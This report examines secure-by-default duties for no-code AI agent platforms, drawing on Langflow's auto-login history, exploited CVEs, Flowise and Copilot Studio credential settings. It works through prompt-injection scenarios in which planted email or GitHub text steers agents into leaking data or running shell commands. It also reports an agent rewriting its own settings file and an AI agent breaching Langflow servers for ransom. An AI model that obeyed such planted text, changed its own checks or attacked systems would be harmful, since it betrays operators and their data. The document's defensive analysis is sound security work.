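# Secure-by-default duties for builders of no-code AI agent platforms

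## What are no-code agent platforms, and why do their default settings matter?

A no-code agent platform lets a user build an AI agent by joining ready-made blocks on a screen, with little or no programming. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) carries out a task by operating other software, for example by looking things up in a mailbox, filling in a web form or changing a customer's record. Until recently, a firm needed a programmer to build one, but a platform lets someone who knows the task do it in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), which announced a visual builder, quotes the Japanese internet company LY Corporation as saying it built and ran its first workflow in under two hours. Some vendors prefer the label "low-code". *Review of Tools for Zero-Code LLM Based Application Development* (2025) separates tools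 that don't allow code from tools that let advanced users add some, but "no-code" commonly covers both.

Four parties are involved in any agent built on a no-code platform. The platform builder is the company or open-source project that makes the platform. The maker, often a non-specialist, uses it to build an agent. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the platform or puts the agent into use, and the model supplier provides the language model. The platform builder chooses the default settings, which apply when nobody has chosen otherwise. They determine, for example, whether visitors must log in, which blocks are available, and whether an agent must ask before it sends an email. The maker or operator can usually change them. If an attacker takes over an agent running on defaults, each of the four parties can plausibly blame another.

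### Blocks, triggers and stored passwords

The maker drags blocks onto a working area, which vendors call the canvas, and draws lines between them to set their order. The popular platform n8n calls its blocks nodes, and Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, describe four types. A trigger node starts the run, for instance when an email arrives or at nine every morning. App nodes act in a particular outside service, such as Gmail or Slack. Core nodes handle general logic (if this, then that) and generic web requests. AI nodes combine a language model with whatever the maker has attached to it, such as tools, a memory or a checker for the format of its answers.

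For example, an office manager at a twelve-person firm wants to stop typing in suppliers' invoices. The manager puts an email trigger on the canvas and connects it to an AI agent that has a browser, a shell and access to the firm's bookkeeping system. The agent uses the browser to open the invoice, since many suppliers send only a link. It uses the shell, a command line that can start any program on a computer, to run a short script that renames the file and moves it to the right folder. It then posts the entry in the bookkeeping system, using a password that the manager typed in once and the platform now stores. The manager writes a paragraph of instructions in plain English, tests the agent on last month's invoices, sees that it works and switches it on. Although nobody at the firm thinks in these terms, the manager is the agent's maker and the firm is its operator.

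The platform stores the password because the agent has to work when nobody is there to log in. If colleagues also use the agent, it may use the manager's login for all of them, an arrangement called maker credentials.

In a simple workflow, the maker draws arrows that set the order of the steps, and the model only fills in text at one step. Tang and colleagues describe a template that checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes, has a model sort the new messages into categories and saves a draft reply to each. In an agent, the maker leaves out some of the arrows, and the model picks the next step, including which tool to use.

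Each tool comes with a name, a short description of its purpose and a specification of the inputs it needs. When an invoice arrives, the platform sends the model the manager's instructions, the text of the email and the list of tools. The model replies only with text, in an agreed format that might name the browser as the tool and give an address to open. Ordinary code in the platform reads the reply, opens the page and returns its text to the model. The model then names another tool, and the cycle repeats until it replies without naming one. When it is time to make the accounts entry, the platform attaches the stored password, which the model need never see. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a component called the orchestrator does this job, and Microsoft's security researchers explain that each message or trigger can lead it to create a new plan with several steps.

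Most of the security problems come from this loop. The model receives the manager's instructions and a stranger's email in one stream of text. Unless somebody has added a check, the platform carries out any correctly formatted request from the model, regardless of whose words led to it.

### The platforms in late 2026

Langflow, Flowise, n8n and Dify are self-hosted tools, meaning an operator can download them and run them on its own machine. This keeps a firm's data under its control, which is much of the appeal, but it also leaves the firm to configure, update and secure the software. In Langflow, a typical example, users drag and drop components onto a canvas. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) rates it as powerful but risky in production without hardening, which means changing a product's settings after installation to make it safer. One reason for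 the risk is that material an agent retrieves often flows straight into the model's input.

With a hosted platform, the builder runs the software as an online service and the customer only logs in. Microsoft Copilot Studio works this way. So did OpenAI's Agent Builder, a canvas launched in October 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was winding the product down and that users would lose access from 30 November. It now directs people who would rather describe a job than program it to workspace agents in ChatGPT, which have no canvas. The user writes what the agent should do, and ChatGPT sets out the steps, connects the tools and tests the result. These agents can run code and use connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), and the company's accountants use one to prepare parts of the month-end close. This is close to what the office manager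 wants. Some self-hosted tools, including n8n, also come as a hosted service, so a customer can't always tell from a product's name who is running it.

The best usage figures come from Microsoft. On an April 2026 earnings call, it reported that nearly 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had active agents built with its low-code and no-code tools (Microsoft, 2026). A company with only one such agent presumably counts toward that share. By late July, nearly 40 million agents were registered in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing them, but that total is not limited to no-code agents (Microsoft, 2026). Self-hosted copies of agent platforms are harder to count because an operator can install one without telling anybody.

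Oversight of these agents has lagged behind their use. Microsoft warns in its documentation that no-code platforms let non-technical users build and deploy agents without central security review. In its Cyber Pulse report of February 2026, Microsoft reported that 47% of organisations had security controls specific to generative AI, and that 29% of employees said they used unsanctioned agents for work. Microsoft sells security products for agents, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Large companies at least have a security department, while in a twelve-person firm the office manager may have to handle security.

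### Why a shell, a browser and a password store are worse together

Suppose a stranger sends the firm an email that looks like an invoice but contains a sentence, in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to do something else. The model receives that sentence along with the manager's instructions and may act on it. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent reads text planted in an email, web page or file and follows it as an instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use the narrower term "indirect prompt injection" for planted text, to distinguish it from commands that an attacker types directly into the chat. The indirect kind matters more for the office manager because the attacker doesn't need an account on the platform and only has to send the firm an email.

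Attacks like this work on real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in which a malicious ticket in Jira, a system for tracking tasks and faults, tricked the AI code editor Cursor into leaking sensitive information. Microsoft researchers also describe a hypothetical scenario very close to the office manager's. A finance agent processes every message that reaches an invoice mailbox, creates records and emails a confirmation to the sender. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge files for sensitive information and send back the results. The orchestrator adds the search to its plan, and the agent's own email tool sends the stolen material to the outsider. The scenario serves to advertise a Microsoft product that blocks the attack, but it illustrates how an attacker could steal data without a password,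 using only permissions the agent already had.

The possible effects of an injected instruction therefore depend on the agent's tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

Security specialists consider remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run programs of their choosing on someone else's machine, among the most serious risks. Normally an attacker has to find a flaw to get it. A shell tool gives the agent this ability by design, and a successful prompt injection in an email passes it on to whoever wrote the email. The attacker can then read, alter or delete any file that the platform's account can access, and can install software that remains after the agent has finished.

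A browser brings in text from pages that strangers control, which gives attackers more places to plant instructions. It can also send information out, since opening a web address or filling in a form passes data to whoever owns the site. An attacker who gets into the password store can log in to the accounts or the mailbox from anywhere, without the agent, until somebody changes the passwords.

Any one of these capabilities alone isn't enough for an attacker. An agent with a browser is a nuisance at worst if it has nothing to steal and no way to act, and a shell is an ordinary office tool if no outsider's text can reach it. The office manager's agent has all of these capabilities, so an attacker can send it instructions through email or a web page, and it can carry them out with the shell. The stored password also puts the firm's money at risk.

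*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two authorised attacks that an IBM Research team carried out on proprietary agent systems in 2025. One followed such a path on a working product, an assistant that reads fault reports on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and proposes repairs. Anyone able to post a report could hide instructions in it. Once the project's owner asked the assistant to deal with the report, the assistant ran the attackers' commands on its host machine. The team then connected the host to a machine of their own and found that the host could reach cloud storage holding copies of other subscribers' code. Removing the shell would not have made such an assistant safe either. Microsoft's researchers regard an agent's whole set of tools as equivalent to code execution, because whoever steers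 the plan can chain the tools together much as a programmer chains commands.

Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that use a language model. In 4,101 of them (68.32%), text from the model could reach an external service such as email, messaging or a database without human approval. Of those, 1,592 also had no checking or branching step in between. Only 167 of all the workflows (2.78%) had a human approval step. These are templates that people chose to publish, many of them probably demonstrations, and the files show how a workflow is wired rather than what happens when it runs. The search also counted a human check only where the file contained explicit signs of one, so the true share with human approval may be somewhat higher, though it would have to be many times higher to change the overall finding.

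The office manager's agent posts straight to the books, but another template in the collection has a safer design. When staff upload invoices to Slack, it cleans up the model's output, looks for duplicates, compares each invoice with existing records and sends ambiguous ones to a person, who approves or archives them.

### Bugs, insecure defaults and unsafe choices

When such an agent goes wrong, the cause may be a programming bug, an insecure default or an unsafe choice by the maker. Each requires a different remedy from different people.

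A programming bug makes software behave in a way its builder did not intend. The GitHub assistant's developers, for example, had allowed it to run only approved commands, but several of those commands had little-known features that could start other programs, so the filter could be bypassed. Only the platform builder (or, for open-source tools, a contributor) can supply a corrected version, which operators of self-hosted copies then have to install.

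An insecure default is different because the software does exactly what its builder meant it to do. Langflow's practice of logging every visitor in automatically is an example. So, roughly, is the second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, a platform on which users assembled chatbot agents from a library of ready-made tools. Its builder saw it as a playground for development and enforced few restrictions, on the assumption that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into real use. The testers could run whatever commands they liked on the hosting machine. They also found that data persisted there between sessions, which created a risk that one customer could see another's. I say "roughly" only in the sense that a default implies an alternative:

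 a setting that a user could have switched. Customers of a hosted service cannot change how the vendor isolates its own servers, so that part of the failure belongs to the platform's design, and no amount of care by a maker would have cured it.

A platform is secure by default if its safe configuration applies without any action or expertise from the user. This offers little protection if the agent can rewrite the configuration. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could modify its own settings file and so run arbitrary commands.

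A maker has made an unsafe choice only if a safer option was available and they turned it down. The office manager might give the agent an administrator's password for the accounts when a login that can only post draft entries would do, or switch off an approval step because the pop-ups are annoying. The hard part is judging how much the maker understood. The developers of the GitHub assistant argued that users who tagged a report for the agent "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this with good reason, because the attackers' instructions could be invisible on the page that the project's owner saw, while the agent read them in full. If the owner could not see the instructions, their consent is a weak reason to call the result their choice.

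One break-in can involve all of these faults. Suppose the stranger's email tells the office manager's agent to file the invoice under a name that contains a shell command. The platform should strip out characters that the shell would read as a command, but a bug in the filter lets one through. The command runs without approval because the platform ships with approval for shell commands switched off, which is an insecure default. The command then opens the password store and finds an administrator's login for the accounting system, which the manager had chosen over a restricted one. The attacker uses it to change a supplier's bank details, and the next payment goes to the wrong account.

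Correcting any one of these faults would have prevented or reduced the harm, but none of the corrections would have made the agent safe, so it isn't useful to look for a single cause. Correcting the filter would have stopped this command, but the same email could still have led the agent to post a false entry, since posting entries is its job. An approval step would have given the manager a chance to notice the problem, provided that the request showed what the command really did. A restricted login would not have kept the attacker out, but it would have prevented the change to the bank details.

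### Why people leave settings alone

Research on other decisions suggests that people often keep default settings, even when their own money is at stake, so an insecure default is likely to stay in place. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, while letting them opt out at any time. Participation was 86% among employees who joined under the new rule and 49% among those who had joined in the year before it. Many of the new participants also kept the company's preselected contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

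Pension plans differ from agent platforms, and people may give a security setting more or less attention than a savings rate. The n8n templates offer a closer, if rougher, comparison. The platform has settings that tell a block what to do when it fails, such as trying again or carrying on, but a maker has to turn them on. Of the 6,003 workflows that Tang and colleagues studied, 1,829 used at least one of the platform's error-handling features, and the other 70% or so used none. Error handling is not security, and leaving it out may be sensible for a demonstration. Still, the people who publish templates are likely to be among the more confident users.

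Some evidence suggests that expertise weakens the effect of defaults. Åsa Löfgren and colleagues (2012) offered people at a conference of environmental economists the chance to offset their travel emissions, and varied which answer was preselected. The preselected answer had no significant effect on their choices. The economists knew the subject and had probably made up their minds already.

To change a default, an office manager has to know that the setting exists, understand what it does and have some idea of what a better value would be. "Run code in a sandbox" means little to somebody who has never heard of remote code execution. The manager may also naturally take the default as advice from people who know the product. An insecure setting causes no visible problem before an attack, since the invoices are still entered correctly every day. The manager will notice a restrictive setting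 the first time it blocks something, and so is more likely to loosen a strict default than to tighten a lax one.

The same inertia can work in the user's favour. In ChatGPT's workspace agents, any action that changes something in a connected app requires approval each time unless the maker selects another option, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*. A maker who keeps this default gets a request for approval before the agent sends an email or edits a record, but would get none on a platform that ships with approval switched off.

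## What happened when agent builders shipped with the login switched off?

ChatGPT's workspace agents ask for approval unless a maker changes that default. Langflow long lacked a more basic protection, because anyone who opened a newly installed copy in a browser became its administrator without entering a password. DataStax, a database company, bought the firm behind Langflow in 2024, and IBM bought DataStax in early 2025, according to The Stack (2026), a technology news site. Langflow has more than 150,000 stars on GitHub, though stars measure interest better than use. Its security record is unusually well documented, partly because security firms ran decoy copies and watched what attackers did to them.

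### From the first login page to version 1.13

Before version 0.5, Langflow logged everybody in automatically. When its developers added accounts and passwords in that version, they kept automatic login as the default, which let existing users upgrade without noticing any change. *Sign up and Sign in*, an early Langflow documentation page, lists the setting as on and explains how to switch it off. With it on, every visitor to the visual editor shares one superuser account, which has full rights over the installation.

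Builders dealt with the risk mainly through warnings. Langflow's current documentation page, *API keys and authentication*, opens with a warning never to expose the server directly to the internet without proper security measures, and to turn automatic login off. The source code has a similar note. In The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), Swati Khandelwal quotes version 1.12.8's description of the setting, which reserves it for development environments, yet that version still had automatic login on by default. Langflow's developers therefore knew that the setting was unsafe on a server, but it was still on for operators who never read the warning.

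IBM, which receives Langflow's vulnerability reports, eventually classed the behaviour as a flaw, publicly listed as CVE-2026-9103. On 2 July 2026 it published a bulletin, *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint*, which rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and listed versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected. One address in Langflow's login system gave any caller who could reach the server a superuser token, which a program presents instead of a password and which stayed valid for 365 days. IBM told operators to move to version 1.10.1 and listed no workaround, although it had tied the flaw to a setting that operators could turn off.

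Disabling automatic login did not always secure Langflow. Langflow used to create a superuser account with "langflow" as both name and password, and was supposed to delete it when an operator disabled automatic login. *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* explains that version 1.10.1 and earlier skipped the deletion if the account had a recorded login, and ordinary use with automatic login created such a record. An operator who followed the documentation's advice could therefore end up with a login page whose administrator password anyone could look up.

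Langflow's notes for version 1.10 prematurely announced the removal of this password. On 14 July IBM reported, in *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026), that Langflow still enforced the standard credentials at startup through version 1.10.1, whatever the operator had configured. Version 1.10.2 fixed this.

Langflow changed the default on 22 October 2026 with version 1.13.0. Its official Python packages, tagged source archives and Docker images (ready-to-run copies, often used on servers) now require a login. The server will not start until the operator supplies a password, and it rejects the old standard password.

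### How a missing login leads to a takeover

A stranger with administrator access to a simple website might read private pages or deface public ones. On Langflow, the same stranger can do far more, because the platform lets users put their own Python code into a block and run it on the server. Makers have good reasons to want this feature, but a visitor whom Langflow has logged in as superuser gets it too, and can achieve remote code execution without exploiting a programming bug.

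The attacker's code then runs with Langflow's permissions, so it can access the stored keys for mailboxes, databases and model providers. Langflow encrypts those keys, but the server also holds what it needs to decrypt them. An attacker who controls the server can usually get both, so an operator who shuts the server down still has to replace every key.

The open login also made ordinary bugs worse. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* describes a flaw in a block meant to let users run Python with only an approved list of extra modules. Python supplies all its built-in functions unless a programmer explicitly withholds them, and Langflow's developers had not done so, so the block restricted very little. An attacker would have needed an account to exploit this if login had been required, but IBM notes that automatic login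 let anyone who could reach the server do it.

A similar flaw, CVE-2026-5027, affected file uploads. Langflow did not properly check the names of uploaded files, so a user could write a file anywhere on the server. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack that, because login was off by default, an attacker could take over the machine with a single request and no credentials.

Some of Langflow's worst flaws, however, had nothing to do with the default. CVE-2025-3248, disclosed in April 2025, affected a feature that checks whether a user's code is valid. Censys' *Unauthenticated Code Injection Vulnerability in Langflow* (2025) explains that Langflow checked function definitions by executing them. Python doesn't normally run a function's body when defining it, but it does run certain other parts of the definition, where an attacker could put commands. The developers had left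 this feature open to callers without a login.

Langflow's developers made another such mistake with profile pictures, which appear on the login screen and so must be available to people who haven't logged in. According to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), anybody could use the picture address to fetch other files, including the secret key that signs Langflow's login tokens. Anyone with that key can forge an administrator's token. Requiring a password would not have stopped either attack, so automatic login doesn't explain all of Langflow's security failures.

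### What attackers did

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. As of its update of 30 October 2026, The Hacker News counted six Langflow flaws in it. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026), in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, give the dates on which CISA added them:

| Flaw | Added to the catalogue | Fault |
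|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 5 May 2025 | No login check on a feature that executed code |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 25 March 2026 | Outsiders could inject code |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 21 May 2026 | Poor checks on which website a request came from |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 7 July 2026 | Users could get past access rules by altering an identifier |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 21 July 2026 | Langflow ran functions from an untrusted source |
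| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | A login bypass joined to a code-running flaw |

The authors work for VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, and their own list is twice as long, with twelve exploited flaws. Only one of the twelve was known to be exploited before 2026.

VulnCheck also set up real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys and recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts against them using three of the flaws. That number measures attackers' activity, not victims. VulnCheck started one decoy on 12 May 2026 with automatic login on. An attacker had a working command line on it by 20 May, and over the following days installed remote-control software and a program to collect passwords and keys. On 30 May that program ran for about twenty seconds and sent what it had collected to an outside server.

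An attacker entered another decoy on 22 April through CVE-2025-3248, a year after a fixed version was available, and began mining cryptocurrency in late May. In June the attacker switched off the system's audit log, used the machine to look for more targets and then moved on to another host.

Attackers often sought keys elsewhere too. Hive Pro's *From Disclosure to Exploitation Overnight of a CVE-2026-33017 Langflow Flaw* reports that attackers searched settings files and running servers for credentials to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and databases. CrowdSec, which pools reports of attacks from its users' machines, saw 275 internet addresses trying to steal Langflow's signing key between 19 and 31 August. Many belonged to machines in one Amazon data centre region in Dublin, so a few people may have been behind most of them. CrowdSec could not confirm that any attempt had succeeded.

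Operators could not always fix the flaws easily. According to Orca Security, the security firm Tenable contacted Langflow's maintainers three times in January and February 2026 about the file-upload flaw, then published it on 27 March. The Stack says the maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix it, which is hard to reconcile with CrowdSec's date of 14 April for version 1.9.0, the release that fixed it. Even three months is a long time for a flaw of this kind. JFrog's *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* found no fix for that vulnerability in version 1.8.2, which was still exploitable, although many users in March believed the release had closed it.

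### Attacks that no longer need an attacker's attention

By the autumn of 2026, breaking into Langflow took little skill. In October the security company Rapid7 added six Langflow modules to Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made attacks that both testers and criminals use (Ferris, 2026, *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow*). Five target critical flaws that allow remote code execution. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) reports that attackers began using another flaw on 29 August. By 1 September, decoys had logged 360 attempts from only about twenty addresses.

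An AI agent also broke in through an unpatched Langflow server and encrypted the victim's data for ransom. The security firm Sysdig documented this operation, called JADEPUFFER, in July 2026. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page that tracks the Langflow flaw, includes several social-media posts about the operation. The posts describe more than 600 different attack programs, and according to one, the agent corrected a failed attempt in 31 seconds.

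Other posts there, from November, concern an internet address that Microsoft had linked to an AI agent hunting for leaked passwords on GitHub. VulnCheck's decoys recorded the same address breaking into Langflow, again through the 2025 flaw, and then finding a way to decrypt the stored keys. The shared address doesn't prove that the agent broke into Langflow, and these short, second-hand accounts are weaker evidence than VulnCheck's own logs. Still, they fit a September post by GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning. GreyNoise counted 3,968 connection attempts against one Langflow flaw and 4,770 against another, all within routine mass scanning.

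A program that tries every address it can find will try those of small firms too. This undermines a common reason for small operators to leave a default alone, which is that nobody would bother to attack them.

### How many copies were on the open internet?

Published counts of exposed instances, meaning running copies that anyone on the internet can reach, range from about 240 to more than 74,000. They were made on different dates with different methods, and the largest was published without a description of its method.

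In May 2025, about a month after the Langflow flaw CVE-2025-3248 became public, Censys, which scans the whole internet and identifies the software it finds, found 1,156 exposed Langflow servers. Of the 647 whose version number it could read, 360 were vulnerable and 287 had the fix. After the fix came out, UpGuard, another security firm, found around 240 Langflow addresses through the search engine Shodan, according to its report *Insufficient Coverage*, an account of a data leak involving WorkCycle and Langflow. When UpGuard tried these addresses, 32% no longer connected. Scans can therefore differ several-fold, and some of the servers they list may no longer be reachable.

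By June 2026 the Censys figure had reached about 7,000. Around the same time, University of Georgia's *Langflow flaw* reported ProCircular's figure of more than 74,000 without explaining how the company counted. ProCircular may have counted several addresses or network ports for one server, included old records of servers that had since closed, or made an error, but nobody can tell without knowing its method.

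The 7,000 figure is the better one. It comes from a company whose scanning method is known and which had produced an earlier count, and a sixfold rise in thirteen months is plausible for a tool that was growing so fast. But it counts all exposed servers, including some that show a login page and presumably a few decoys. VulnCheck put the number that were both active and vulnerable only in the hundreds. None of the counts shows how many operators had left automatic login on, which is the number that would matter most here.

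Sherlock attributes these exposed servers to people who put a prototype on a public address to show a colleague or client and never took it down. CrowdSec gives a similar explanation and adds that the people who run Langflow are usually developers and platform engineers. If they leave servers open, an office manager who doesn't know what a port is can hardly be expected to do better.

### Flowise, where the main fault was a bug

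Flowise, another self-hosted canvas for building agents, had a comparable crisis for a different reason. Its block for connecting agents to outside tools was supposed to read the connection details a user typed in as data, but it executed them as code (CVE-2025-59528). An attacker could therefore type in a program instead of the details and take over the server. Estimates of the number of exposed Flowise instances range from 12,000 to 15,000, more than Censys found for Langflow.

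Flowise's developers had not chosen to let strangers run code this way, and a warning about settings could not have replaced a corrected version. Langflow's developers, however, had chosen automatic login and could have changed it in any release by altering one value. A platform builder can plausibly say that it did not know about a bug, but not that it did not know about a default it had documented.

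Exposure to the internet made both cases worse. A Flowise server behind a company firewall still had the bug, but outsiders could not reach the server.

### What the new default left in place

Version 1.13 protects new Langflow installations better than existing ones. Many existing operators have automatic login set to "true" in a settings file, perhaps copied from an old guide. According to Langflow, this setting overrides the new default, so upgrading alone does not turn automatic login off for them. Turning it off stops new anonymous sessions but does not cancel existing sessions and access keys. An attacker who created an access key in the summer can keep using it until someone revokes it. In *Langflow*, a German guide for operators, Cornelißen (2026) advises anyone whose copy was open to the internet to treat all service keys stored there as stolen and replace them.

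Langflow's documentation still lists other permissive defaults. Even with logins switched on, anyone who can reach a server can register an account unless the operator has disabled this. New accounts stay inactive until a superuser approves them, which reduces the risk. The cross-site settings deserve more attention because, by default, they let any website send requests to Langflow through a user's browser with login details attached. Langflow's developers call this a security risk in production and tell operators to list the permitted sites. The cookie settings limit what a browser will attach, but attackers have already used a related flaw, CVE-2025-34291 (in the table above), which involved a failure to check where requests came from. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned in May that the flaw could lead to full compromise of a system.

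The ability to run user-written code also remains on by default. This is reasonable for a tool whose users want to write code, but a stolen account or a careless user can still give an attacker control of the server.

The late change also caused problems for existing users. On an old installation, the account that owns all the flows may have a password that Langflow generated but never displayed, so an operator who upgrades without preparing can't log in to it. The official fix is to restrict access to the server, temporarily turn automatic login back on, and set a new password. Operators who put off the upgrade to avoid the login change also keep two critical flaws that IBM announced on 28 October, because only version 1.13.0 fixes them. Version 1.12.8, released the same day as 1.13.0, still has them. If the developers had made the change in version 0.5, when they first wrote the login page,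 far fewer people would have had anything to migrate.

### Did automatic login suit a tool for one person's laptop?

The best defence of the old default is that Langflow began as a tool for trying out ideas on one's own computer. If only the owner can reach the program, a password protects against almost nobody and adds a step before the user can judge the tool. Many development tools work this way, and the note in Langflow's source code reflects the same thinking. On this view, whoever moved the program to a public server without reading the instructions is at fault.

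A login page is mostly a nuisance on a program that only its owner can open, and people who see enough pointless prompts learn to click through them. But Langflow's developers also supported use beyond laptops. They offered Docker images, documented how to deploy the software, and built a shareable playground where outside users could chat with a finished flow. Because the product has a feature for outside users, it is hard to treat running it on a public server as misuse. Reiter and colleagues argue that Langflow's design itself makes internet exposure more likely.

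Running Langflow on a laptop was not entirely safe either. IBM warned in the July bulletin that the open cross-site settings, together with automatic login, could let any website steal a token through a visitor's browser. If a developer runs Langflow locally and opens a malicious page, the page can get a superuser token from the local copy unless the browser blocks the request, even if the developer has put nothing on the internet.

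Langflow's developers could also have logged people in automatically only while the software accepted connections from the same computer, and required a password once an operator opened it to a network. MongoDB, a database maker, had years earlier made its software accept only local connections by default. The rule wouldn't have been perfect for Langflow, because a relay server in front of it can make outside visitors look local, and a Docker image has to accept outside connections to be useful. But the Docker images could have required a login from the start, as they now do, without inconveniencing lone experimenters, since hardly anyone installs one just to avoid typing a password on a laptop.

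## Whose access does a shared agent use?

Customers of a hosted platform decide who may talk to an agent and whose login the agent uses when it acts, although they run no server and so cannot leave automatic login on, as some Langflow operators did. If they choose badly, a stranger or a curious colleague can read confidential records without breaking into anything.

The best evidence is about Microsoft Copilot Studio because Microsoft documents its settings in detail and several security firms have attacked agents that run on it.

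### How one login comes to serve everybody

Suppose the office manager rebuilds the invoice agent on a hosted platform, which again stores the manager's login to the bookkeeping system. The manager then shares the agent with the other eleven people at the firm, who often want to know whether a supplier has been paid. A warehouse worker who has never had an account in the bookkeeping system asks the agent that question. The model picks the bookkeeping tool, and the platform attaches the manager's login to the request. The bookkeeping system checks what the manager may see, which is everything, and returns the answer.

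The worker could just as easily ask the agent what everybody earned last month, if the payroll is in the same system. The manager may have told the agent to discuss only supplier payments, but a persistent user can often get a model to ignore that instruction. The bookkeeping system's log will record the lookup as the office manager's. This can also defeat a common protection against fraud, in which one employee enters a payment and another approves it. If the manager may approve payments and the agent has a tool for that, anybody in the chat may be able to do both. Microsoft's security researchers therefore treat an agent that runs on its maker's login as a path to privilege escalation, in which someone gains more access than the organisation gave them.

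An outsider can also use the manager's login through prompt injection, by putting instructions in an email that the agent reads. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy because it holds one person's authority and can't detect when it is using that authority for someone else.

The alternative is to have each user sign in, which Copilot Studio calls end user credentials. The worker gets a sign-in prompt when the agent first needs the bookkeeping system, and the agent can do only what the worker's account allows. This keeps colleagues from using the manager's access. It does not stop prompt injection, since a planted instruction still runs with the access of whoever is using the agent at the time. If that is the manager, the attacker still gets the manager's access.

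### What a new Copilot Studio agent does by default

Microsoft claims in its documentation that agents are secure by default, and three settings support the claim. A new agent requires users to sign in with a Microsoft work account. Only the maker can use it until they share it. Its connectors (ready-made links to other services) and automated flows use the end user's credentials. If a maker changes any of these settings, an automatic scan warns them before publication. Pentyala (2025), a blogger who walked through the process, reproduced the warning that anyone the maker shares the agent with can use the original author's credentials.

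Copilot Studio's computer-use tool, which works a Windows machine through a virtual mouse and keyboard, is an exception. By default, it runs on the maker's credentials and can operate any website or application. In the tool's documentation, which still carries a preview label, Microsoft warns that anyone using a shared agent with this credential setting can act with the maker's access on that machine. The setting suits agents that work unattended, which is what Microsoft mainly recommends the tool for. But of everything on the canvas, this tool comes closest to the office manager's browser and stored passwords, and its default is the permissive option. Older "classic" chatbots are another exception, since Microsoft set them up to require no login.

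In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security firm BeyondTrust says that Copilot Studio uses the creator's own credentials for a tool's connection by default. For connectors, this contradicts Microsoft's documentation, and two makers' accounts support Microsoft's version. On the blog It Ain't Boring, a maker describes end user credentials failing repeatedly until a switch to the maker's own login, after which the tool "just worked". Duffy (2026), writing on Microsoft's support forum, also had to look for the maker option. Neither would have needed to switch if the maker's login had been the default. Maxwell-Stewart may be describing the settings that the agents he sees end up with, rather than the defaults.

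Pluto Security, which tested the product in 2026, concludes that "The platform ships unlocked", though it bases this mostly on other settings, such as the computer-use defaults. The firm also used public search engines to find three working business agents that anyone with the link could open. Microsoft does block computer use on agents that require no login. When the computer-use model typed a test password into a web form, the screenshots showed only dots, but the model's written account of its steps included the full password. The platform stores that account in a table that some support and administrative staff can read.

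### Ten common misconfigurations

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers published ten misconfigurations that they kept finding in organisations' agents and explained how most of them come about. One involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

| Misconfiguration | How it comes about |
|---|---|
| Whole organisation can use the agent | Sharing broadly is quick and easy |
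| Agent requires no login | Maker turned login off for a test, left the default alone or thought it optional |
| Agent sends raw web requests instead of using connectors | Maker copied a sample or was testing an internal address |
| Agent can email whomever the model chooses | Maker added email for notifications and never restricted the recipients |
| Unused agents and connections stay live | Teams forget about them |
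| Agent runs on the maker's login | Convenience during development, or the tool's default |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | Maker pasted them in while debugging |
| Unreviewed MCP tools | Active by default, copied from another agent or left on too long |
| Agent has no instructions | Maker left them out or incomplete |
| Agent has no owner | The owner left the organisation |

Microsoft illustrates the list with a help-desk agent. A support worker connects it to an internal database through an MCP tool and decides that it needs no login, since only colleagues will use it and the data belongs to employees anyway. According to the researchers, this simple agent has more than half of the ten risks. The post gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common each mistake is, and it promotes Microsoft's own detection software.

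Even so, the list complicates the case for secure defaults. Copilot Studio's documented defaults for sharing, login and credentials are safe for an ordinary new agent, yet the researchers keep finding unsafe settings in use. Some of these may come from older chatbots and the computer-use exception. The rest must come from makers who changed a safe setting, and who would have seen a warning if the scan was already in place.

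### When a shared account makes sense

Makers sometimes have sensible reasons for running a shared agent on one person's login. Duffy wanted every user of an agent to get answers from ServiceNow, a system companies use to track IT requests, and judged that one person's read-only access was enough for all of them. If everybody is entitled to see the data, a separate sign-in for each colleague adds a step without protecting anything. Microsoft recommends the maker's login for low-risk lookups, such as finding a support team's phone number from a postal code, and the user's own login where only certain people may see the data.

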